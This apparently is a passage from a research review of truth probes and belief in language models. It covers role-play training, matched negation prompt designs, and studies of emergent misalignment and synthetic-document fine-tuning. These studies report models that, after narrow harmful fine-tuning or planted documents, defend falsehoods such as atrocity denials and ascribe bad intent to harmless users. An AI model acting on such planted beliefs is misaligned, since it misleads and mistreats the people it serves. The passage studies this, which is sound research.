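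They induced the characters in four ways: by describing the character in the system prompt, by putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the test, by fine-tuning the model on 300 exchanges in character, and by Open Character Training. This last, longer procedure trains the model to match a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, here harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely.

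One test of whether a model would stand by a claim presented the claim as the model's own statement, followed by the reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. Truth scores are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
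|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figure for Open Character Training is the rise in era-believed claims relative to era-false ones, and the last row concerns claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Even so, the first row suggests that a model can assert a claim in character without accepting it as true. Fine-tuning on conversations made the model identify itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but it rarely defended the character's false beliefs, and its truth scores barely moved. It often withdrew a claim without leaving the role.

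The results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The model defended era-believed claims slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its falsehoods, but its truth score changed less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues think the model was beginning to internalise a worldview. A model trained to play a firm character might also defend claims without any change of belief, but this one defended era-false claims only 13.5% of the time, so general firmness can't be the main cause.

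#### Whether the truth probe follows the character

With a system prompt alone, truth scores fell for every kind of statement. At layer 30 they fell by 0.91 for era-believed claims and 1.88 for era-false ones, in the probe's raw units. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between these drops "protection". It was positive for all fifteen characters, so scores fell less for the character's beliefs than for era-false claims, but the probe still didn't classify those beliefs as true.

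In Llama, the larger model, much of this protection doesn't depend on the particular character. Biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of claim, facts mixed together from the other characters produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia-style facts produced about 0.33. A good part of the effect may arise because a historical setting makes historical claims more coherent. In Qwen 3 8B, however, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

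Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's, no more than expected for two random directions. The model's activations apparently contain information about which falsehoods people of an era accepted, and this information lies almost entirely outside the truth direction.

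The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because every claim in the second probe's training data was false, so that probe could not learn about truth. Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosines predict transfer between probes poorly. The truth probe's scores are more persuasive. They averaged −1.10 for era-believed claims and −0.97 for era-false ones, against +0.41 for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. Whether people of the era believed a claim therefore hardly affected its score. The 95.2% may partly reflect wording, because a superseded theory reads differently from a made-up historical event. A text classifier like Garg's would show how much.

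Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe could be tracking coherence or likelihood, and one of their results is weak evidence that it does. After training on conversations, era-believed claims scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true, a rise of only 0.05. The original model must therefore have scored them at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods, before it took on any role. Their plausibility would explain this, although a change of subject matter can also shift a probe's scores. Scoring the negated claims as well would help distinguish truth from plausibility. If emergent misalignment makes the model treat a falsehood as true, the score of the falsehood's negation should fall, whereas a rise in the plausibility of the subject would raise both scores.

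### False, fictional and invented statements

A truth probe may also give a claim a low score because the model does not know whether it is true. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied statements that are neither true nor false in the ordinary way. Some, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", come from well-known fiction that appears often in many models' training data. Others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", use invented names that no model can have learned anything about.

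Researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, using sixteen models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They then retrained it with one group of the other statements relabelled as true, and counted how many of its classifications changed. The models' activations stayed the same, so the changes show how close the relabelled group is to the boundary between true and not true.

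Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 8.2% of verdicts, while relabelling the invented ones changed up to 40%, with the largest changes in word definitions. If false, fictional and invented statements formed a single "not true" group, relabelling either the fictional or the invented ones should have changed about as many verdicts. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than linguistic form. On their account, models represent well-known fiction in a region of its own and unfamiliar claims among the factual ones.

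The different rates could have other causes. The dataset has more invented statements than fictional ones (3,500 versus 2,448 for word definitions, and 1,752 versus 700 for cities), and relabelling more statements should move the boundary further. Dies and colleagues also found that the fictional names have a distinctive distribution of letter pairs, while the invented names closely match real ones. A probe can therefore pick out the fictional statements partly by their spelling, without changing how it classifies the rest. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that "not true" is one category, but weaker evidence that familiarity divides it.

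This matters for any study that infers rejection from a low truth score. The equation *τ* = *c* × *p* assumes that core truth is either +1 or −1, but a model has no such value for claims about Norminsk. Negation can distinguish rejection from ignorance. If a model rejects "Paris is in Australia", then "Paris is not in Australia" should score high. If it has no information about Norminsk, neither a claim about the place nor its negation should score high. The dataset contains both affirmative and negated statements with invented names, so researchers could compare their scores.

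### Training on documents that describe a world

Playing a character adds a point of view to a model that already has its own, whereas training on documents that report something as fact might change the model's own view. *Social Priors* fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. All four sets describe the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI chatbots, but each attributes a different main motive to users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals or simply finishing the task.

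The researchers applied the original model's **t**_G unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. In each copy, the claims of its own world had a higher truth score than those of the other three worlds. Plausibility could explain this result, because training on thousands of documents about exploitative users makes a sentence about such users more familiar.

Negation gives a sharper prediction. Let *c* be +1 if the model accepts a claim and −1 if it rejects it. By the same algebra as for the translation study, "not" changes the claim's score along **t**_G by

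−2*c* |**t**_G|² + *k*

where *k* is whatever "not" adds to the score of every sentence. If *k* is small, the score should fall for claims about the model's own world and rise for claims about the others. The four worlds disagree about users' *main* motive, so accepting one account means rejecting the rest, and their negations should then count as true. If the score measured only familiarity with the subject, "not" would change it by about *k* for all four accounts.

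The researchers report that the preference for the model's own world is robust to negation. That supports the relative form of the prediction, in which "not" lowers the scores of a model's own claims compared with rival ones. The relative form is weaker than predicting that the score falls for the model's own world and rises for each of the others, because a large *k* could push all the scores the same way. The measurement also uses only five phrasings of each claim and three training runs per world, so it covers few sentences. Still, familiarity alone doesn't predict the result. Coherence is harder to exclude, since denying the main claim of the training documents contradicts them, and "true in this model's world" may mean little more than consistent with what the model has learned.

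The models' answers agree with the probe. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the models chose their own world's account in all 240 multiple-choice answers. Estimates of users' motives still differed between the copies after a system message told each model that its fine-tuning had contained false information. The effect appeared even when documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text.

The beliefs also affected decisions that the documents never described. In one game, a model could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. After reading that the partner had exploited others, the model trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 of its $10 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. This is the kind of evidence needed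 to show commitment, because the model used the claim to draw conclusions about something else.

However, the models' choices did not closely follow their beliefs. When AI users had a record of returning money, the models trained on exploitative and on helpful users expected almost the same amount back ($14.90 and $15.20), but sent $3.70 and $8.60 respectively. Of the OLMo models, the one trained on exploitative users expected slightly more from a stranger than the one trained on helpful users did, but still sent less. Some of the behaviour may come from a change in the models' general disposition towards people rather than from any particular belief about what users do.

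The contrast with role-play may come from the training text. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their characters on conversations that all answered the same 300 questions, such as what smell brings back a memory. Few of the answers would have asserted that light travels through an aether, so training would have done little to teach the model that claim. This explanation does not easily account for emergent misalignment, which moved the truth scores further than anything else they tried, even though medical advice contains no claims about historical atrocities either.

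### The model's own earlier answers

In ordinary conversation, people often commit to a claim by answering a question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measured how this changed the model's answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, after "Is chess a sport?" and the inserted answer, the model might be asked whether chess is physically demanding. The experiment covered 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions.

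If ℓ is the log odds of "Yes" over "No" on the second question, the coupling between two questions is

ℓ after a first answer of "Yes" − ℓ after a first answer of "No"

A positive value means the first answer shifts the second toward the same answer. Armstrong also defines a commitment direction for each question from that question alone, which is the activation at the forced "Yes" minus the activation at the forced "No". If the directions for two questions are similar, the first answer should affect the second more strongly.

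On chess-like topics that were not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and was generally higher in larger ones. It still ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the activations before the answer. In versions of the models with random weights, it was mostly near zero. Removing a single direction shared by all topics left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%.

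"Commitment" may overstate what this direction represents. The two conversations differ only in the word "Yes" or "No", so the difference between their activations must partly reflect those words. A habit of repeating the last answer would produce positive coupling everywhere. That habit alone doesn't explain Armstrong's results, because the similarity of the directions predicted both the sign and the size of the coupling. But nothing in the construction of the direction ties it to whether chess is a sport, and the direction doesn't distinguish accepting a claim from continuing a pattern of answers.

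Later layers also use the direction inconsistently. In base models, a fixed step towards "Yes" pushed the second answer towards "No" for 0% to 21% of questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, this happened for 14% to 49%, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 96%. In that model, changing only the system prompt reversed the effect of the attention heads that read the direction. Changing the system prompt shouldn't change whether a belief, such as that chess is a sport, counts for or against other claims.

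Plausibility is a smaller problem here than in the probing studies, since the same question precedes both answers and the effect appeared however confident the model was. The experiment measures something very close to coherence. As with steering, a question about falsehood would distinguish acceptance from a tendency to say "Yes", because a model that has accepted that chess is a sport should answer "No" to "Is it false that chess is a sport?"

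The intervention suggests that being bound by an earlier answer is separate from judging a question on its own. When Armstrong removed the shared direction everywhere except at the first token, at most 14% of the coupling remained in the 19 instruction-tuned models, and 16 of them still gave the same answer to at least 90% of questions asked alone. If the models used the direction as the truth value for answering, removing it should have changed more of those answers.

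#### Wrong answers that a model keeps

A truth probe can come to track whether a model keeps its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a short factual question was correct, then kept the probe fixed while a user asked again, agreed, disagreed or offered another answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, as a measure of truth should. It also rose when the model kept a wrong answer, on 79 of 80 distinct questions.

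Repetition explains part of this. When the model keeps its answer, that answer is already in the conversation. So is a correct answer that the user has just supplied, which the model usually copies word for word. Repeated text could raise the score of a probe that partly measures how likely the text is. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell when the model adopted a wrong answer from the user, even though that answer was also in the conversation.

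The higher score also does not show that the model had become committed to its mistakes. It kept its wrong answers mostly because it had no alternative. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected only 2 of 81 persistent errors, but when Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of them, compared with 62% of the answers it had got right. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it for 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. The probe result is so far a finding about Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, because it did not hold on new questions in the four other models Tran tested.

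## How to build matched prompts that separate the candidates

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" differ in truth value, polarity and the presence of the word "not", so any of these could be the reason a probe scores them differently. The pair also can't be used to test whether a probe responds to core truth (whether the sentence is true once "not" is removed), because core truth is the same in both sentences.

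Adding "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" solves much of the problem, because in that pair "not" turns a false statement into a true one. The proposed design below starts from these four statements and combines published methods, though no single study seems to have included all of it.

### Three contrasts from four averages

The researcher writes all four statements about each of many cities and averages the probe's scores for each kind. Call the averages AT (affirmative and true), AF (affirmative and false), NT (negated and true) and NF (negated and false). Then

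truth = (AT + NT − AF − NF) / 4

core truth = (AT + NF − AF − NT) / 4

polarity = (AT + AF − NT − NF) / 4

As is usual in a two-by-two experiment, each contrast adds the averages where a property is +1 and subtracts those where it is −1. NF is +1 for core truth because a negated statement such as "Paris is not in France" is false only when its core, "Paris is in France", is true.

Suppose, to invent an example, that AT is 2.2, AF is −1.8, NT is −1.2 and NF is 0.8. Then

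truth = (2.2 − 1.2 + 1.8 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.5

core truth = (2.2 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 1.2) / 4 = 1.5

polarity = (2.2 − 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.2

This probe's output depends mostly on core truth. Because the overall average is zero, the value in each cell is 0.5*τ* + 1.5*c* + 0.2*p*. For negated true statements, that is 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.2 = −1.2. The first two contrasts are *g* and *h* from earlier.

If the scores within each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this probe has an AUROC of 0.998 on affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. Testing it only on affirmative statements would make it look like an excellent truth probe. The single pair about France would also be misleading. Its difference, AT − NF, is 1.4, which is twice the sum of the truth and polarity contrasts and does not include the contrast of 1.5.

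The contrasts need error bars, which should come from resampling whole cities because the four statements about one city are not independent. Laubrock similarly resampled whole pairs of matched statements. To compare layers, it also helps to divide each contrast by the standard deviation within cells, because the scale of activations can differ between layers.

### Other ways to negate, and other places for "not"

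In the four basic statements, "not" always denies the whole claim, and nothing else does. A few more sentences break that link:

| Sentence | Contains "not" | Core truth | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in France | yes | +1 | −1 |
| Paris, which is not in Asia, is in France | yes | +1 | +1 |
| It is not the case that Paris is not in France | twice | +1 | +1 |
| Seven is irrational | no | +1 | −1 |
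| Pi is irrational | no | −1 | +1 |

For the last two rows, the affirmative core is the statement with "rational" in place of "irrational".

The second sentence tests whether the probe detects negation or just the word "not". The scope of "not" ends at the second comma, so the main claim is still affirmative. If the score moves as far as it does for "Paris is not in France", the probe is responding to the word.

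Researchers can take similar sentences from existing datasets. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) collects cases where the scope of the negation is smaller than the clause. It leaves out sentences like "The house is not big, it is huge", and this design should too, because the "not" only corrects the choice of word and the house is still big. CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations, includes passages edited to change the negation's scope.

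Double negation shows whether a probe treats any "not" as a reversal. If the probe tracks truth value, its score for a doubly negated statement should be about the same as for the affirmative one. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the negations, as people do. The researcher should therefore also ask the model whether each sentence is true, and treat a probe's failure as informative only where the model answers correctly.

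#### Prefixes compared with "not"

A direction that works only for statements negated with "not" may represent the word rather than the reversal of truth value. To test this, researchers can use opposites without "not", such as "larger" and "smaller", or negative prefixes and suffixes. The opposites must leave no middle ground. "Rational" and "irrational" qualify for real numbers, but "happy" and "unhappy" do not, because a person can be neither.

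Some of these forms may be harder for models than others. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compared them by training models to predict, from one sentence of Wikipedia, whether the next one contains a negation. They used 167 words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "unable", 36 single words, such as "not", and 11 phrases, such as "no longer". Each type supplied the same number of examples. As a control, they trained the models on ordinary next-sentence prediction with affirmative text. The table gives accuracy on CondaQA.

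| Model | Before training | Control | Prefixes and suffixes | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 46.0% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 48.6% | 32.3% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 58.9% | 51.8% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 59.3% |

Training on prefixes and suffixes helped most in all four models. Their greater variety could have explained this, so Tan and Blanco repeated the experiment with six negations of each type and 10,476 examples of each. Prefixes and suffixes still came first, though in Llama3.2-3B they beat phrases by only 59.6% to 59.5%.

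Tan and Blanco say the control training substantially degraded performance, but in RoBERTa-large it accounts for 9.8 of the 13.9 points gained. The gains in the 3B model are tiny. These results measure the models' answers, so they don't show whether "not" and "un-" share a direction in the activations.

Before the extra training, RoBERTa-large answered 57.2% of the questions about single-word negations correctly, but only 51.3% of those about prefixes and suffixes. If a direction learned from "not" fails on "irrational", the model may not have processed the prefix properly, so its answers need checking here too. Choosing the words also takes some care. Tan and Blanco reviewed their classifications by hand, since "a-" is negative in "atypical" but not in "attention".

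### Words, length and subject matter

Tariq and colleagues used invented words so that a probe couldn't succeed through familiar associations. A prompt might contain the rule that nothing is both a wug and a fep, along with either "every dax is a wug" or "every dax is a fep". The statement "A dax is a wug" is then true in half of the prompts and false in the other half, with the same wording throughout. Because the prompt determines whether the statement is true, this control can't show how the model combines "not" with facts it learned in training.

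"Not" also makes a sentence longer. If length adds a constant to the score, it changes only the polarity contrast, but its effect may not be that simple. To match the lengths, the researcher can add a filler such as "indeed" to the affirmative statements. Poulis and colleagues similarly used control prompts with the same number of tokens as the question prompt when they tested the effect of asking for a judgement. Statements should also end with the same token, and each country should appear equally often in all four cells. Otherwise the probe's score can depend on the final word or the country.

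None of the three contrasts measures topic, because all four city statements have the same topic. The researcher therefore needs the same four cells for an unrelated subject, such as which animals are birds. The topic contrast is half the difference between the two subjects' overall averages. In the invented example, the city statements average 0, so if the bird statements averaged 4, the topic contrast would be −2, larger in size than any of the other three. The researcher has to calculate it before subtracting each dataset's average activation, because the subtraction removes the difference between the subjects.

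#### Splitting the data

Testing on subjects absent from the training data shows whether the probe has learned something more general than facts about particular cities. All variants of a statement about one subject should stay on the same side of the train/test split. A stricter split also keeps each verb or adjective on one side, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

Random train-test splits can mislead by pushing a probe's accuracy below chance. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reports truth probes with accuracies below 50% on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B whose weights the author had shuffled. In the comments, the author traced this to the split. The full dataset had equal numbers of true and false statements about India, so if most of those in the training set happened to be true, most of those in the test set had to be false. A probe that learned to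 label statements about India as true would then get most of the test statements about India wrong.

One would also expect a core-truth probe to score below chance on negated statements. To avoid confusing the two explanations, the researcher should balance each country within the training and test sets separately.

The post also raises a problem for the truth contrast itself. It reports that linear probes could find combinations of unrelated properties, such as whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". Truth value is such a combination, the product of core truth and polarity, so the model might represent it without using it.

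As a check, the researcher can put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before the statements and test whether a probe can recover the product of speaker and polarity as easily as the truth value. It is unclear how common such products are. One commenter tried a similar combination in another model and reached at most 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach even if the product isn't represented. Another argued that a model must combine other properties with "not" to understand negation.

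#### Baselines from the wording

A text classifier given only the sentences, without the activations, measures how well the text alone predicts the label, as it did for the number statements. Garg recommends deciding what information the baseline may use before looking at the probe's scores and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting a series of baselines that each use more information than the last. Here the first could use only the presence of "not", the second all the words, and the third pairs of words. Each should be tested on the same three contrasts as the probe.

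Laubrock used two further checks in the study of who wrote a text. The first was a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. The second repeated the probing with labels shuffled within matched groups. For the negation test, the researcher would shuffle the labels among the four statements about each city. A contrast that remains after shuffling points to a fault in the procedure.

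### Which layers and positions to read

A result at one layer may reflect a temporary stage of processing, so the researcher should plot all three contrasts at every layer. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart differs between tasks. Picking the layer with the largest truth contrast would also favour the conclusion that the model represents truth. If the analysis needs a single layer, the researcher should choose it using a separate set of statements, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

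Some results can be predicted from the token position. "Paris is indeed in France" and its three variants are identical up to "is", so all the contrasts there must be exactly zero. At "indeed" or "not", only polarity can differ. Core truth and truth value can appear only from the country name onward. If either appears earlier, there is a mistake in the data or the code.

After that point, it may be worth reading both the word that "not" applies to and the final token. Nguyen and colleagues extracted directions at both. Poulis and colleagues read only the final token and acknowledge that truth could be distributed elsewhere or stored in a form that a linear probe can't find.

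### Crossing negation with assertion

To separate truth value from commitment, the researcher puts each of the four basic statements after three openings of equal length:

- "It is the case that …"
- "Some people still say that …"
- "Let us now suppose that …"

Only the first asserts the clause that follows. The "not" has to stay inside that clause, because "Some people do not say that Paris is in France" denies that those people say it, not that Paris is in France. Word counts only approximate token counts, so the researcher should check the lengths with the model's own tokeniser.

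For known facts, a topic signal should leave all three contrasts near zero after every opening. A core-truth signal should give the same core-truth contrast after every opening, and a signal for the clause's truth value should give the same truth contrast. If the truth contrast shrinks after "Some people still say that", the probe might be tracking whether the clause is asserted, or it might be tracking the truth of the whole sentence, which can be true even when the clause is false.

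Invented places make a better test of commitment because the model has no facts about them. Each prompt presents "Norminsk is in Jamoates" or "Norminsk is not in Jamoates" after one of the openings. It then says that any supposition is over and ends with the same test sentence, "Norminsk is in Jamoates". For each opening, let

*K* = (score of the test sentence after the affirmative clause − its score after the negated clause) / 2

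The following predictions come from the definitions, and no study has yet tested them in this form:

| What the score reflects | *K* after "It is the case that" | *K* after "Some people still say that" | *K* after "Let us now suppose that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core truth or truth value from stored facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The earlier word "not" | not zero | the same | the same |
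| What the text asserts | large | small | small |

If the test sentence scores 0.9 after the assertion and −0.7 after its denial, *K* is 0.8. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.1 when the prompt only presents the clause as something people say, *K* is 0.1. The difference of 0.7 between the two values of *K* is due to assertion, or to something that changes with it.

The main rival explanation is that the activations track coherence. A text is incoherent if it asserts something it has just denied, but not if it asserts something that others deny, so a coherence signal would produce much the same pattern as a truth signal. Even a clean result would therefore show only that the activations follow what the text asserts.

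We judge whether the model accepts the claim by its answers. After the assertion that Norminsk is in Jamoates, the model should answer no when asked whether that is false. It should also answer that a national law passed in Jamoates applies in Norminsk, which it has to infer because the prompt doesn't state it.

### Changing the activations

A researcher can test whether the model uses the direction behind a contrast by finding that direction with statements about some subjects and adding it to the activations for statements about other subjects. The researcher then measures how the log odds of "true" over "false" change in each of the four cells.

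| Direction added | Affirmative true | Affirmative false | Negated true | Negated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a true statement | up | up | up | up |
| Towards a true core, before the model applies "not" | up | up | down | down |
| Towards affirmative polarity | little change | little change | down | up |

A direction that only makes the model more likely to answer "true" would also produce the result in the first row, so that result still has to be checked with the question about falsehood described in the section on steering.

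The choice of control directions matters as much as the choice of test direction. Random directions in the whole activation space may have little effect because the activations hardly vary along them. Laubrock therefore made 50 control directions from random combinations of the 20 main directions of variation within the classes being compared. He made another 50 by splitting a class randomly in half and subtracting one half's average from the other's. He calculated the p-value from the rank of the tested direction's effect among the effects of these 100 controls. He also recorded how often the shifted activations stayed within the range seen in unmodified texts, since a model's response to activations it never normally produces is hard to interpret.

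Nguyen and colleagues counted an example only if the model had translated the negation correctly without steering, so that they would not mistake an existing error for a successful reversal.

A test for commitment should intervene on the earlier clause and measure the effect on a later answer. Schouten and colleagues intervened on both affirmed and negated premises, moving the negated ones towards "true". Testing both helps because damage to the activations could weaken an affirmed premise but is less likely to make a negated one count as true.

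### What each pattern would justify

The conclusions below are inferences from the design, and each applies only to the model, layers and kinds of statement tested.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Only the topic contrast is large | The activations distinguish subjects |
| The polarity contrast is large, and a "not" outside the main claim has the same effect | The probe detects the word "not" |
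| The polarity contrast extends to prefixes, and a "not" outside the main claim has no effect | The probe detects negation |
| The core-truth contrast is the largest on new subjects and exceeds the wording baselines | The probe mainly reads core truth, or association if the two always agree in the data |
| The truth contrast is the largest, but only for "not" | The probe reads the truth value of statements negated in that one way |
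| The truth contrast is the largest across "not", double negation, prefixes and invented words, and exceeds the baselines | A linear probe can read truth value in general, at least for simple statements |
| Adding the truth direction also raises "true" in all four cells, beyond the controls, and lowers "yes" to the question about falsehood | The model's answers depend on that direction |
| *K* is large after an assertion and small after the other openings | The activations follow what the text asserts, or its coherence |
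| The model's answers and conclusions about the invented place change in the same way | The model accepts the claim within that conversation |
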